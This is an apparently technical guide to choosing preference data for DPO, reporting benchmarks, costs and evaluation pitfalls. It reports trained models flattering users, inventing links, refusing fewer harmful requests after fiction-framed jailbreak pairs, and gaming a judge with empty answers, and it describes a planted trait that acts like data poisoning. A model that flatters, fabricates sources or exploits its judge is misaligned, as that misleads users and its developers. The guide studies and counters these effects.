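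The algorithm, GAP-DPO, samples ten candidate responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and computes the utility of each, which in the experiments was ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the user's own text. It scores every pair of candidates, keeps the highest-scoring pair for each prompt, and trains with DPO for five epochs. A simpler version drops the factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$, so it pairs the candidate with the highest utility with the one with the lowest. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Llama-2-7B.

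| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, user's text against a sampled response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| Best result from an earlier method | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.227 | 0.341 |
| Best against worst candidate | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

GAP-DPO beat the best earlier method by 7% to 17%, but nearly all of that gain came from the utility gap. The model-dependent factor made a noticeable difference only for headlines. The comparison also favours GAP-DPO because it chose its training pairs with the same measure that the test used. On METEOR, a different measure of overlap, GAP-DPO scored 0.299 for the book reviews, below plain DPO's 0.314.

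Jin and colleagues also tried generating new candidates and choosing new pairs after every epoch. This had no clear advantage over keeping the first selection, probably because a given response's utility doesn't depend on the model, so only the candidates and the small correction from $\hat z$ could go out of date. Scores based on margins or gradients change more during training. To decide whether to rescore, a developer can save a checkpoint partway through the run, rescore a few thousand pairs and count how many would cross the cut-off. If few would, a single selection is enough.

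## Checking what the selected pairs teach besides the preference

Training on selected pairs can raise win rates or preference accuracy and still make the model worse at mathematics, more willing to help with dangerous requests, or more likely to flatter. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score, for example, fell by more than half after Selective DPO. Most of the scores described so far measure what a pair teaches about the preference, so a developer has to check for side effects separately.

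### General ability

Preference training often lowers a model's scores on general benchmarks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ask which pairs cause it. Their selection method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores, which together take at most one pass through the reference model. The first score uses the reference margin, the difference in per-token log-likelihood between the two responses before any preference training:

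$$\Delta p=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

If this margin is large and positive, the reference model already favours the chosen response and has little to learn from the pair. DPO pushes on the pair anyway, because its implicit margin starts at 0 like every other pair's. If the margin is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong existing preference, which may take large parameter changes. The risk score therefore rises in both directions:

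$$s=\alpha\max(0,-\Delta p)+(1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta p)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 because positive margins were more harmful in their experiments. With this setting, a margin of +0.4 has a risk of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a margin of −0.4.

The second score rises with the difference in length between the two responses. To explain why length matters, Kim and colleagues split DPO's margin into two parts. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the per-token log-likelihood ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to the reference model, $\bar a$ the average of the two, and $\bar\ell$ the average length. Then

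$$\frac{m}{\beta}=\underbrace{\bar a\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)}_{\text{length part}}+\underbrace{(a_w-a_l)\,\bar\ell}_{\text{quality part}}$$

The table gives three pairs with the same margin.

| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | $a_w$ | $a_l$ | Length part | Quality part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | +0.005 | −0.005 | 0 | 2 |

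In the first two rows, the likelihood of every token has changed by the same amount in the chosen and rejected responses, so the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. Yet the loss has fallen as much as in the third row. In the second row, the chosen response has even become less likely. The other part is called "quality", but it also includes any difference in style.

The third score measures how much the words in the prompt and chosen response overlap with a sample of general benchmark data. It uses TF-IDF, which represents each text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. BALIGN rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on word overlap, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. One extreme pair can distort this rescaling. If the two responses in one pair differ in length by 5,000 tokens, every difference below 500 tokens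 ends up between 0 and 0.1 and barely affects the total. A developer could avoid this by converting each score to a rank first.

To test the scores one at a time, Kim and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by each score, split them into fifths and trained Llama on each fifth. They measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. The table shows how many points each model lost in general ability and gained in preference accuracy.

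| Fifth of the pairs | Reference margin: lost | Gained | Length: lost | Gained | Word overlap: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

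The reference margin gives the clearest result. The fifth of pairs with the most extreme margins did by far the most damage and taught the preference poorly, so a developer loses little by dropping them. Some of these pairs may have a very short response, since an average over a few tokens can easily be extreme.

Word overlap had no clear relation to the loss of ability, but pairs with more overlap taught the preference less well. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation that such pairs interfere with what the model already knows, because interference should have lowered the benchmark scores too. Perhaps pairs that look like benchmark questions have less in common with the conversations in the test set.

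In the main comparison, every selection method kept 5% of the pairs. These are the results for Llama on the harmlessness data.

| Training data | General ability lost | Preference accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| LESS, 5% | 2.02 | 3.94 |
| BeeS, 5% | 3.00 | 9.37 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.41 | 10.53 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

The small budget accounts for nearly all of the protection, since random selection avoided 4.34 points of the loss and BALIGN avoided 4.49. With three epochs and batches of 128, training on 5% of the data takes about 50 updates, compared with about 1,000 for the full dataset, so the model has less opportunity to drift. BALIGN's main advantage over random selection here is in preference accuracy, which rose by 3.8 points more. The advantage was larger with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 0.70 points of ability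 and gained 3.46 points of accuracy with random selection, but lost 0.13 and gained 8.37 with BALIGN.

Training on less data doesn't prevent damage if the selector picks the wrong pairs. Selective DPO did as much damage with 5% of the data as training on all of it. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 80.6% to 68.6%, and its GSM8K score fell from 84.9% to 77.1%. With BALIGN, the two scores were 78.6% and 84.6%.

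Llama's preference accuracy started at 45.3%, below chance, and reached 56.1% with BALIGN. Kim and colleagues compute this accuracy from total log-likelihoods, so part of any change may reflect response length. Nobody judged the models' replies to harmful requests, which can get worse even as training separates the pairs better. For example, DPO on pairs with high CHES scores lowered refusal rates. The benchmark results are good evidence that BALIGN limits the loss of ability, but nobody has yet tested whether its models behave better in conversation.

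### Lessons that nobody intended

Benchmarks can't reveal behaviour changes they don't test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find out from the data what DPO will teach a model. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of neural networks. Most of their experiments use Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs from the developers of the OLMo models.

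The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal state at each token as a short list of active features. This autoencoder has about 65,000 possible features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The analysis of the pairs has four steps.

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 clusters, such as one for Jewish and Christian religious texts.
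2. Group the preference pairs by which clusters are active in either response, ignoring which response is the chosen one. This produced 512 groups.
3. For each pair and each cluster, take the share of features that are active in the chosen response and subtract the share that are active in the rejected one.
4. Compare the average difference within each group of pairs with the average for all other pairs, and keep only results that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

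If 8 of the 20 features in a cluster are active only in the chosen response and 3 only in the rejected one, the difference is +0.25. The second step has to ignore the labels, because groups based on the chosen-minus-rejected difference would show such differences by construction. The comparison in the fourth step removes dataset-wide tendencies, such as longer chosen responses.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by generating responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measuring which clusters had become more or less active. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes across the whole dataset, but only 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. These prompt-specific groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. A developer who reads 200 random pairs has an 18% chance of seeing at least one from such a group, so reading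 a random sample is no substitute for grouping the data first.

One unwelcome prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. Many of the pairs behind this prediction use fiction as an excuse for a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post about the research, quotes a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, where the model plays a rogue AI that must find a dealer in some substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

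DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while raising general benchmark scores. The largest model was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data instead of Dolci, so the problem isn't limited to one dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of what they learned was a general readiness to comply, which is desirable when the request is harmless.

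Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They filtered out examples or tokens, subtracted a score for the trait from the reward, and steered the model's internal state towards the trait during training. They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting the trait during training and removes it afterwards. For DPO, the steering and prompting methods replace the margin $m$ in the loss with

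$$m+\lambda\,\big(A(y_w)-A(y_l)\big)$$

where $A(y)$ is how much the steering or the instruction raises the log-likelihood of response $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the added term is 2 for a pair. At the first step, the pair's weight then drops from $0.50\beta$ to $0.12\beta$. The trait already accounts for the preference, so the model has less reason to change its general behaviour.

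For safeguards, subtracting a score from the reward worked most consistently. It increased refusals of harmful requests without similarly increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering could only stop the model from learning from the bad pairs, but a stronger reward correction could make the model more careful than it was before DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from these experiments.

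The researchers also planted a trait deliberately, so that they knew its cause. They rewrote the responses for 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data to mention goblins, and added preference pairs for another 5% of prompts in which the chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its outputs on unrelated tasks, so a trait in a small share of the data can become common in a model's outputs. All four types of remedy greatly reduced the mentions of goblins, and Goodfire reports that its pipeline also identified the trait in the data. However, the researchers used separate examples written to show the trait when they applied the remedies, and a developer facing an unknown problem wouldn't have such examples.

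The naturally occurring, prompt-specific behaviours were harder to remove. After DPO on Dolci, the model praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories, recognised which benchmark a question came from, and gave more links in answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The best remedy for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Invented links were still more common than before DPO.

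The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. The fine-tuning data contained a larger group of similar examples, so DPO may have strengthened a tendency the model already had. Filtering only the preference data can therefore miss the source of a problem.

Correcting one trait can also change others. Training models to use less bold text usually made other formatting, such as tables and emojis, rarer too, because many of the detectors responded to decorated text in general. A developer who filters against one habit needs to test whether the model keeps the related habits they want.

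Goodfire sells this kind of analysis as part of Silico, its platform for developing models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. But the datasets are public, so anyone can check whether they contain the pairs Goodfire describes. A developer without a sparse autoencoder can approximate the first part of the method by grouping pairs by topic and comparing how often the chosen and rejected responses in each group refuse, flatter or include links.

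### Selectors with similar accuracy and different behaviour

The Goodfire study examines whole datasets. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, test what the choice of selector adds, although only for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B chat model on examples that different selectors chose during training from a pool of about 300,000. Every run used the same number of selected tokens, so selectors that favoured long responses didn't give the model extra training. The table shows averages over three runs at a 10% budget.

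| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average tokens | Sycophancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Highest quality rating | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Most varied topics | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |

Models trained on pairs selected by loss and by quality had task scores within a point of each other, but their refusal rates for harmful requests differed by more than eight points. Selecting by loss led to the worst combination of refusals, since the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than with random selection. A developer who looked only at the task scores would have no reason to expect this.

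To trace these changes to the data, Zeng and colleagues divide an attribute's share of the selected examples by its share of the pool. For the quality rule, this ratio was 1.68 for long answers and 1.47 for refusals, which matches the model's longer answers and more frequent refusals. For the loss rule, it was 1.31 for answers that agree with the user's premise, which matches the model's higher sycophancy.

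The ratios don't always predict how the trained model behaves, though. The loss rule also selected more refusals than average, with a ratio of 1.25, yet the model trained on its pairs refused fewer harmful requests, possibly because many of the extra refusals were replies to harmless prompts. A developer should therefore count refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

Preference pairs also need separate counts for chosen and rejected responses. Suppose 10% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected responses in the pool are refusals, and a selector changes these shares to 15% and 5%. Refusals still make up 10% of all responses, so a combined count shows no change, but the selected pairs now reward refusing.

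The paper's overall measure of drift is hard to interpret. The paper defines it by dividing each change by the variation between random runs, then combining the results into one number. The loss rule scores 0.42. If the changes were weighted equally, this score would mean that no behaviour had moved by even half the variation between runs, which seems hard to reconcile with the differences in the table. The paper reports that variation only for the task score, so readers can't tell how much of the gap in refusals is due to chance.

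Drift scores can still be compared across budgets because they share one scale. Under the loss rule, drift fell from 0.57 when the selector kept 1% of the pool to 0.29 when it kept 25%. A smaller selection can differ more from the pool, so a developer who keeps few pairs to protect general ability has more reason to check what those pairs have in common.

Zeng and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the selection's total score when its average attributes differ from the pool's. Applied to the quality rule, this correction reduced drift from 0.36 to 0.13 and lowered the task score by only 0.2 points. Balancing topics alone reduced drift only to 0.29 and left most of the change in length, since a selection with varied topics can still have a uniform style.

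The correction matches the selection to the pool, so it preserves whatever the pool already teaches. Applied to Dolci, it would keep the same share of pairs that reward harmful compliance as the full pool. A developer should remove known bad pairs from the pool before applying the correction.

### Effects on later training

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, and a data selection that helps in one round may make the next round harder. The same three researchers tested this in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn, selecting 25% of the data each time. The table gives the score on the current task, a measure of how quickly the model learned the next task, and the average drop on earlier tasks.

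| Selection rule | Current task | Speed on next task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Most varied | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| With long-term terms | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

The gradient rule did best on the current task and worst on the other two measures. The rule in the last row adds three terms to an ordinary score. One rewards examples unlike those already selected, one rewards examples that help on a small set of possible future tasks, and one penalises repeated choices from the same skill or gradient direction.

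The first-order reasoning used for influence scores also explains how this can happen. Suppose the current task improves when the first parameter increases, and the next task improves when the second one does. Steps of (1, 1) and (1, −1) help the current task equally, but the second step harms the next task. A score based only on the current task is the same for both. Yang and colleagues found that the loss and gradient rules selected examples whose gradients were concentrated in fewer directions, so whether they help a different next task depends more on chance. The effect was strongest when consecutive tasks had little in common.

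This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results for BALIGN. The paper describes the model only as open, with about 8 billion parameters, and lists alternative datasets for some stages without saying which it used, so the experiment would be hard to repeat. The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning. For a developer whose last training stage is DPO, the speed of later learning matters little. But selection in an earlier fine-tuning stage can still affect DPO, because the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model. DPO penalises drift from that model, so it does not push the model to lose habits it already has.

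### Checks before and after training

Before training, compare the selected pairs with the whole pool:

1. Measure the lengths of chosen and rejected responses separately, and the difference within each pair. Do the same for the reference margin, and read the pairs at both extremes.
2. Group the pairs by topic and look for groups that the selector has nearly removed or kept far more often than the rest.
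3. Label a sample of prompts as harmful or harmless. For each kind, count the pairs in which only the chosen response refuses and those in which only the rejected one does. Include requests framed as fiction.
4. Count other habits on each side, such as flattery, agreement with false premises, lists and links. Open some of the links.
5. Search the earlier fine-tuning data for any unwanted behaviour found in the pairs.

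After training, test the starting model, the model trained on the selection and one trained on a random selection of the same size, using the same prompts and settings:

1. Report each general benchmark separately, since an average can hide a large drop in mathematics or instruction following.
2. Measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests on separate sets of prompts. With 400 prompts, a refusal rate near 80% has a standard error of 2 points, so a set of that size can reveal an eight-point change but not a one-point change.
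3. Compare the length and formatting of the answers, and test for sycophancy with prompts that contain false claims.
4. Write new prompts for the unusual groups found before training, because general tests are unlikely to cover them.
5. If more training will follow, run a short part of the next stage from each model, then compare how quickly they learn and how much they forget.
6. When a behaviour gets worse, remove the suspected pairs, replace them with random ones from the pool and train again. If the behaviour remains, look for its source in other pairs or in an earlier stage.

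## Testing the selection against random choice and counting its cost

Scoring data is worthwhile if it makes training cheaper or the trained model better, and each claim needs its own comparison. For cost, the alternative is training on the whole pool. Suppose scoring costs $S$, one training run on the whole pool costs $T$, and the developer keeps a share $f$ of the data and trains $k$ models on it. Selection saves compute when

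$$S+k f T<kT,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>\frac{S}{(1-f)\,T}$$

If scoring takes as much compute as one full training run and the developer keeps half the data, the developer starts saving compute with the third model. Choosing a random half takes no compute, so scoring is justified only if it produces a better model. The improvement should also be larger than the developer could have gained by using $S$ for more data or more training.

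### Active selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the model generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. Oh and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose which pairs the judge labels. Their selector, active preference learning, first takes the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of the model's own responses. Among those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin in either direction.

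The experiments started from SFT versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained each for 625 steps. The data were samples of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. The judges were a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, the safety model Beaver-7B, the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 and three sizes of GPT-5. The study covers 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, with three runs per selector.

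Random choice had the higher average win rate against the SFT model in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection did in the other 10. The table shows five of these combinations, with the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Dataset, judge and model | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
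| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. Active selection took about 20 times as long and gave no consistent gain.

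The second row shows a win rate close to 98% alongside a clear loss of general ability. In a more extreme case, when Gemma-2B was trained with the Beaver judge, the average length of its answers to 16 test prompts fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently rated empty answers above many of the SFT model's answers.

The third row is the main exception in favour of active selection. With random choice, accuracy changed by −9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90 across the three runs. With active selection, it changed by +0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.36. One collapse of about 28 points and two almost unchanged runs would produce roughly the mean and spread seen for random choice. In the last row, active selection has the larger spread, with a standard deviation of 18.90. Standard deviations exceed 10 points in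 six of the 27 combinations for random choice and in three for active selection. If each reflects a single collapsed run, that is 6 of 81 runs against 3 of 81, which could easily be chance. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training. Stopping a run when answer length or benchmark accuracy drops would protect against collapse with less compute.

The study covers one selector and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the models being trained generated all the responses. This last limit matters most to a developer with a fixed dataset. Responses from the current model are all fairly relevant to it, so a random sample includes few worth removing. A fixed dataset may include more of them, because it can contain wrong labels and responses from unrelated models. BeeS, for example, beat random selection by about 5 to 10 points on UltraFeedback, so the online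 result is not evidence against filtering a fixed dataset.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, introduces DOTA, another selector that has beaten random choice in online training while using almost the same resources. DOTA chooses questions before the model has answered them. It groups the questions into clusters and samples a few from each. It then favours clusters where the current model gives the rejected responses more probability than the chosen ones, with a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried. The table gives averages over three runs for Llama-3-8B.

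| Questions used in each round | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Nine benchmarks with fixed answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| BeeS, 30% | 11.3 | 41.56 | 59.97 |
| DOTA, 30% | 6.0 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| All | 19.8 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

BeeS takes almost twice as much compute as DOTA because the model must answer every question before BeeS can score the pairs. DOTA scored 3.5 points higher than random choice on tests with fixed answers, which is good evidence that selection can help in online training.

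The explanation for the gain is less convincing. The paper treats the gap between the two log-likelihoods as a measure of gradient size, but two pairs with the same gap can have very different gradients. The gap is also a sum over tokens, so DOTA tends to favour questions where the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A random draw spread evenly over the same clusters would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

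### Single-response data at scale

Most selection studies for supervised fine-tuning choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, then enlarged the pool to 5.8 million and still selected 10,000. The table shows average scores when they selected separately for each of seven tasks.

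| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss per token | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss per token | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool should help a good selector because it contains more good examples. But it also magnifies any flaw in the score, because the top 10,000 examples are only 0.2% of the large pool, compared with 5% of the small one. This probably explains why selecting by high loss got worse with the larger pool. RDS+, which compares internal representations, improved by about four points.

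Whether a method seems to work can depend on the random baseline. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together, plain random selection averaged 44.5 and balanced random selection averaged 47.5. One method based on text embeddings scored 45.3, above the first baseline but below the second. RDS+ scored 50.9, within 0.1 points of training on all 5.8 million examples.

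RDS+ also had information that random choice did not, because its target examples came from the same benchmarks as the test. When Arena-Hard instructions were the targets instead, its score fell only to 50.4. But with Llama-3.1-8B and a newer pool, the same change lowered its score from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 for balanced random choice.

RDS+ has to run the model once over the whole pool. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Ivison and colleagues trained for two epochs, so scoring 5.8 million examples took as much compute as training on about 970,000 more random ones, if lengths are similar. They estimate that scoring is worth the compute when the developer selects roughly 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, it is better to use the compute to train on more random examples.

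Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted scoring and training against a single compute budget and trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They always used a 7B model to compute both the gradients for LESS and perplexity, which ranks examples by loss per token. The next table converts their compute figures into shares of one training pass over their pool of about 100 million tokens.

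| Scoring method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Small embedding model | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

With a fixed amount of training data, LESS did best. With a fixed amount of total compute, word overlap and embeddings did better for the 7B and 13B models, because LESS used too much of that compute before training began. Perplexity and LESS were worthwhile only for the 70B model, and only when training used more than 5% of the data.

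To find the crossover points, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method:

$$P=P_0+(\bar P-P_0)\left(1-e^{-\lambda C/C_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the score before training, $\bar P$ is the score after training on everything, $C$ is the total compute for scoring and training, and $C_{\text{full}}$ is that total when training uses the whole pool. A larger $\lambda$ means the method gains more from each unit of compute. Extrapolating these curves suggests that perplexity scoring is worth the compute when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient scoring when it is about 10 times the size. Reusing the gradients for several target tasks also helps. With a 7B model, LESS matched the best use of compute at 10 tasks and beat it at 20.

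The curve assumes that every method ends at the same score as training on everything, so selection can save compute but can't produce a better model. That assumption is often reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, but several preference selectors have beaten training on all the pairs. A developer who wants the best model and has enough compute for the scoring may reasonably choose a method that Yin and Rush would call inefficient. Their size ratios are also untested for DPO.

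### What it costs to score preference pairs

The table gives the estimated extra compute for each method, measured in training passes over the whole pool. The estimates assume that a forward pass takes a third as much compute as training on the same text, that responses have similar lengths, and that the developer has stored the reference model's log-likelihoods. In every method except BeeS, the scoring model is the same size as the trained one.

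| Score | Extra work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap already in the dataset | None | 0 |
| SamS | Forward passes for the pairs it leaves out of each batch | 0.2 |
| BeeS, 3B scorer for an 8B model | Brief training of the scorer and two forward passes | 0.3, plus a reward-model pass |
| Reference margin or CHES | One forward pass of the reference model | 0.3 |
| Preference variance | Five new responses per prompt | 0.8, plus a reward-model pass |
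| LossDiff-IRM | Warm-up, auxiliary model and two forward passes | 1.9 |
| Exact influence | Warm-up and a gradient for every training and validation pair | 2.3 in theory |
| Selective DPO | Six models trained on half the pairs, each scoring the other half | 4.0 |

Actual times can differ greatly from these estimates. For the 5,000 pairs on the 1B model, Zhang and colleagues needed ten hours on one H100 chip to compute exact influence, but only about 5 minutes to compute LossDiff-IRM. At the same speeds, their full UltraFeedback split would take about 75 hours with exact influence and 50 minutes with LossDiff-IRM. A gradient should take only about three times as long to compute as a forward pass, yet exact influence took roughly 120 times as long as LossDiff-IRM. Most of that time probably went into handling full-size gradients one pair at a time, which LESS avoids.

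The five minutes for LossDiff-IRM cover only the forward passes. Training the warm-up and auxiliary models accounts for most of its compute in the table. The final training on 64% of the pairs for two epochs adds the equivalent of 1.3 epochs on all the pairs, for a total of about 3.2. Training on all the pairs for two epochs takes 2. LossDiff-IRM therefore uses less data but about 60% more compute, which is justified only if it produces a better model.

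Selective DPO takes even more compute. Training its scoring models takes three full runs and training its final model takes another half, for a total of 3.5 runs, compared with one for ordinary DPO. Computing the losses takes three forward passes over the pool, which adds about one more run. With the training compute alone, a developer could train seven models on random halves of the pool with different settings and keep the one that scores best on a development set. This would be a fairer comparison than a single DPO run.

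A developer who changes the learning rate, $\beta$ or the share of pairs kept can reuse the same ranking, which spreads the compute used for scoring over several training runs. By the formula at the start of this section, Selective DPO begins to save compute with the ninth model trained on the same half of the data. If a 3B model ranks the pairs for a 7B model, the saving begins with the fourth model, although Gao and colleagues found such a ranking slightly less useful than the 7B model's own.

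Pang and colleagues reused the validation losses that Gao and colleagues had published, so they did not need to do the six scoring runs. Selective DPO did poorly in their comparison, possibly because the losses did not suit their starting models. Rating gaps are safe to reuse with any model because they depend only on the judge, but reference margins and CHES scores go out of date when the developer replaces the SFT model. Online training uses new pairs each time, so there are no old scores to reuse.

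### Comparisons that flatter a selection method

A small subset can look good compared with the full pool simply because training on it takes fewer updates, as in the BALIGN experiments. A random subset used for comparison needs its own run, with the same schedule and number of updates as the selected one. A checkpoint from partway through the full run isn't a good substitute, because the learning rate has not yet come down.

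Using the same reward model to select data and judge the results favours methods that copy that model's biases. If a reward model scores bulleted lists too highly, selecting by its scores trains the model to write more of them, and its scores then rise on the same reward model. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the judge that labelled the pairs was also used to compute the win rates, and the Gemma model that had stopped answering still beat its SFT version. A judge from another model family would help, but tests with fixed answers are safer because they don't depend on a judge.

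Choosing cut-offs by their scores on the test benchmark also inflates results. Zhang and colleagues tried four settings for each of LossDiff-IRM's two cut-offs, giving up to 16 combinations, and report the effects on the same benchmarks as their main results. If 16 settings were equally good and their scores varied by 1.5 points through chance, the best would look about 2.7 points better than it is. This can't explain all of LossDiff-IRM's 11-point gain over random selection for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, but it could explain many of the smaller gains in this field. Random selection should get the same number of tuning attempts.

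Few studies train enough models to detect small differences. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With three runs per method, a difference has to exceed about 3.4 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with five runs it has to exceed about 2.2. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for random choice, drawing new data each time, but ran each of the other methods once, so readers can't see how much chance affects the best-scoring method. Repeating only the final training isn't enough either, because changing the warm-up data can change both the selection and the result, as the LESS experiments showed.

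Longer answers can raise a win rate, so a study should report the average length alongside the length-controlled win rate. It should also report the share of empty answers, because Beaver's preference for them shows that a bias can also favour short answers.

### A minimal test

The following test is enough to decide whether to use a selection method, provided the developer also checks for the side effects described in the previous section.

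1. Set aside test prompts that nobody will use for tuning. Before training, choose the main measure and the smallest gain that would justify the cost of scoring.
2. Tune the cut-offs and learning rate on separate development prompts. Give random selection the same number of tuning runs.
3. Run the selection method three times from the start, with new warm-up data each time if it needs any, and train one model on each selection.
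4. Draw three random subsets of the same size and train a model on each, with the same starting model, schedule and number of updates. If the pool combines several sources, draw another three subsets that are balanced across them.
5. Train one model on a selection by the cheapest available score, such as the dataset's own rating gap. An expensive score should beat this as well as random choice.
6. Train at least one model on the whole pool if the budget allows. Without this run, the developer can't tell whether any selection was necessary.
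7. Evaluate every model with a judge that had no part in labelling or selection, and on benchmarks with fixed answers. Read some of the outputs, especially if the win rate is very high.
8. Add up the compute for warm-up, scoring, generation, tuning and training. If random selection was much cheaper, give it the difference, for example by training on a larger random subset, and compare again.
9. Report the score of every run as well as the averages. If the gain is smaller than the minimum set in step 1, use the random subset. If it is larger but the runs overlap, add two more runs of each kind before deciding.

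With half the pairs kept, steps 3 and 4 take as much compute as three full training runs, or four and a half with the balanced subsets, plus the compute for scoring three times. For Selective DPO, the scoring alone would add about 12 runs. A developer without that much compute can test the method on a smaller model first and drop it if it doesn't beat random choice there.
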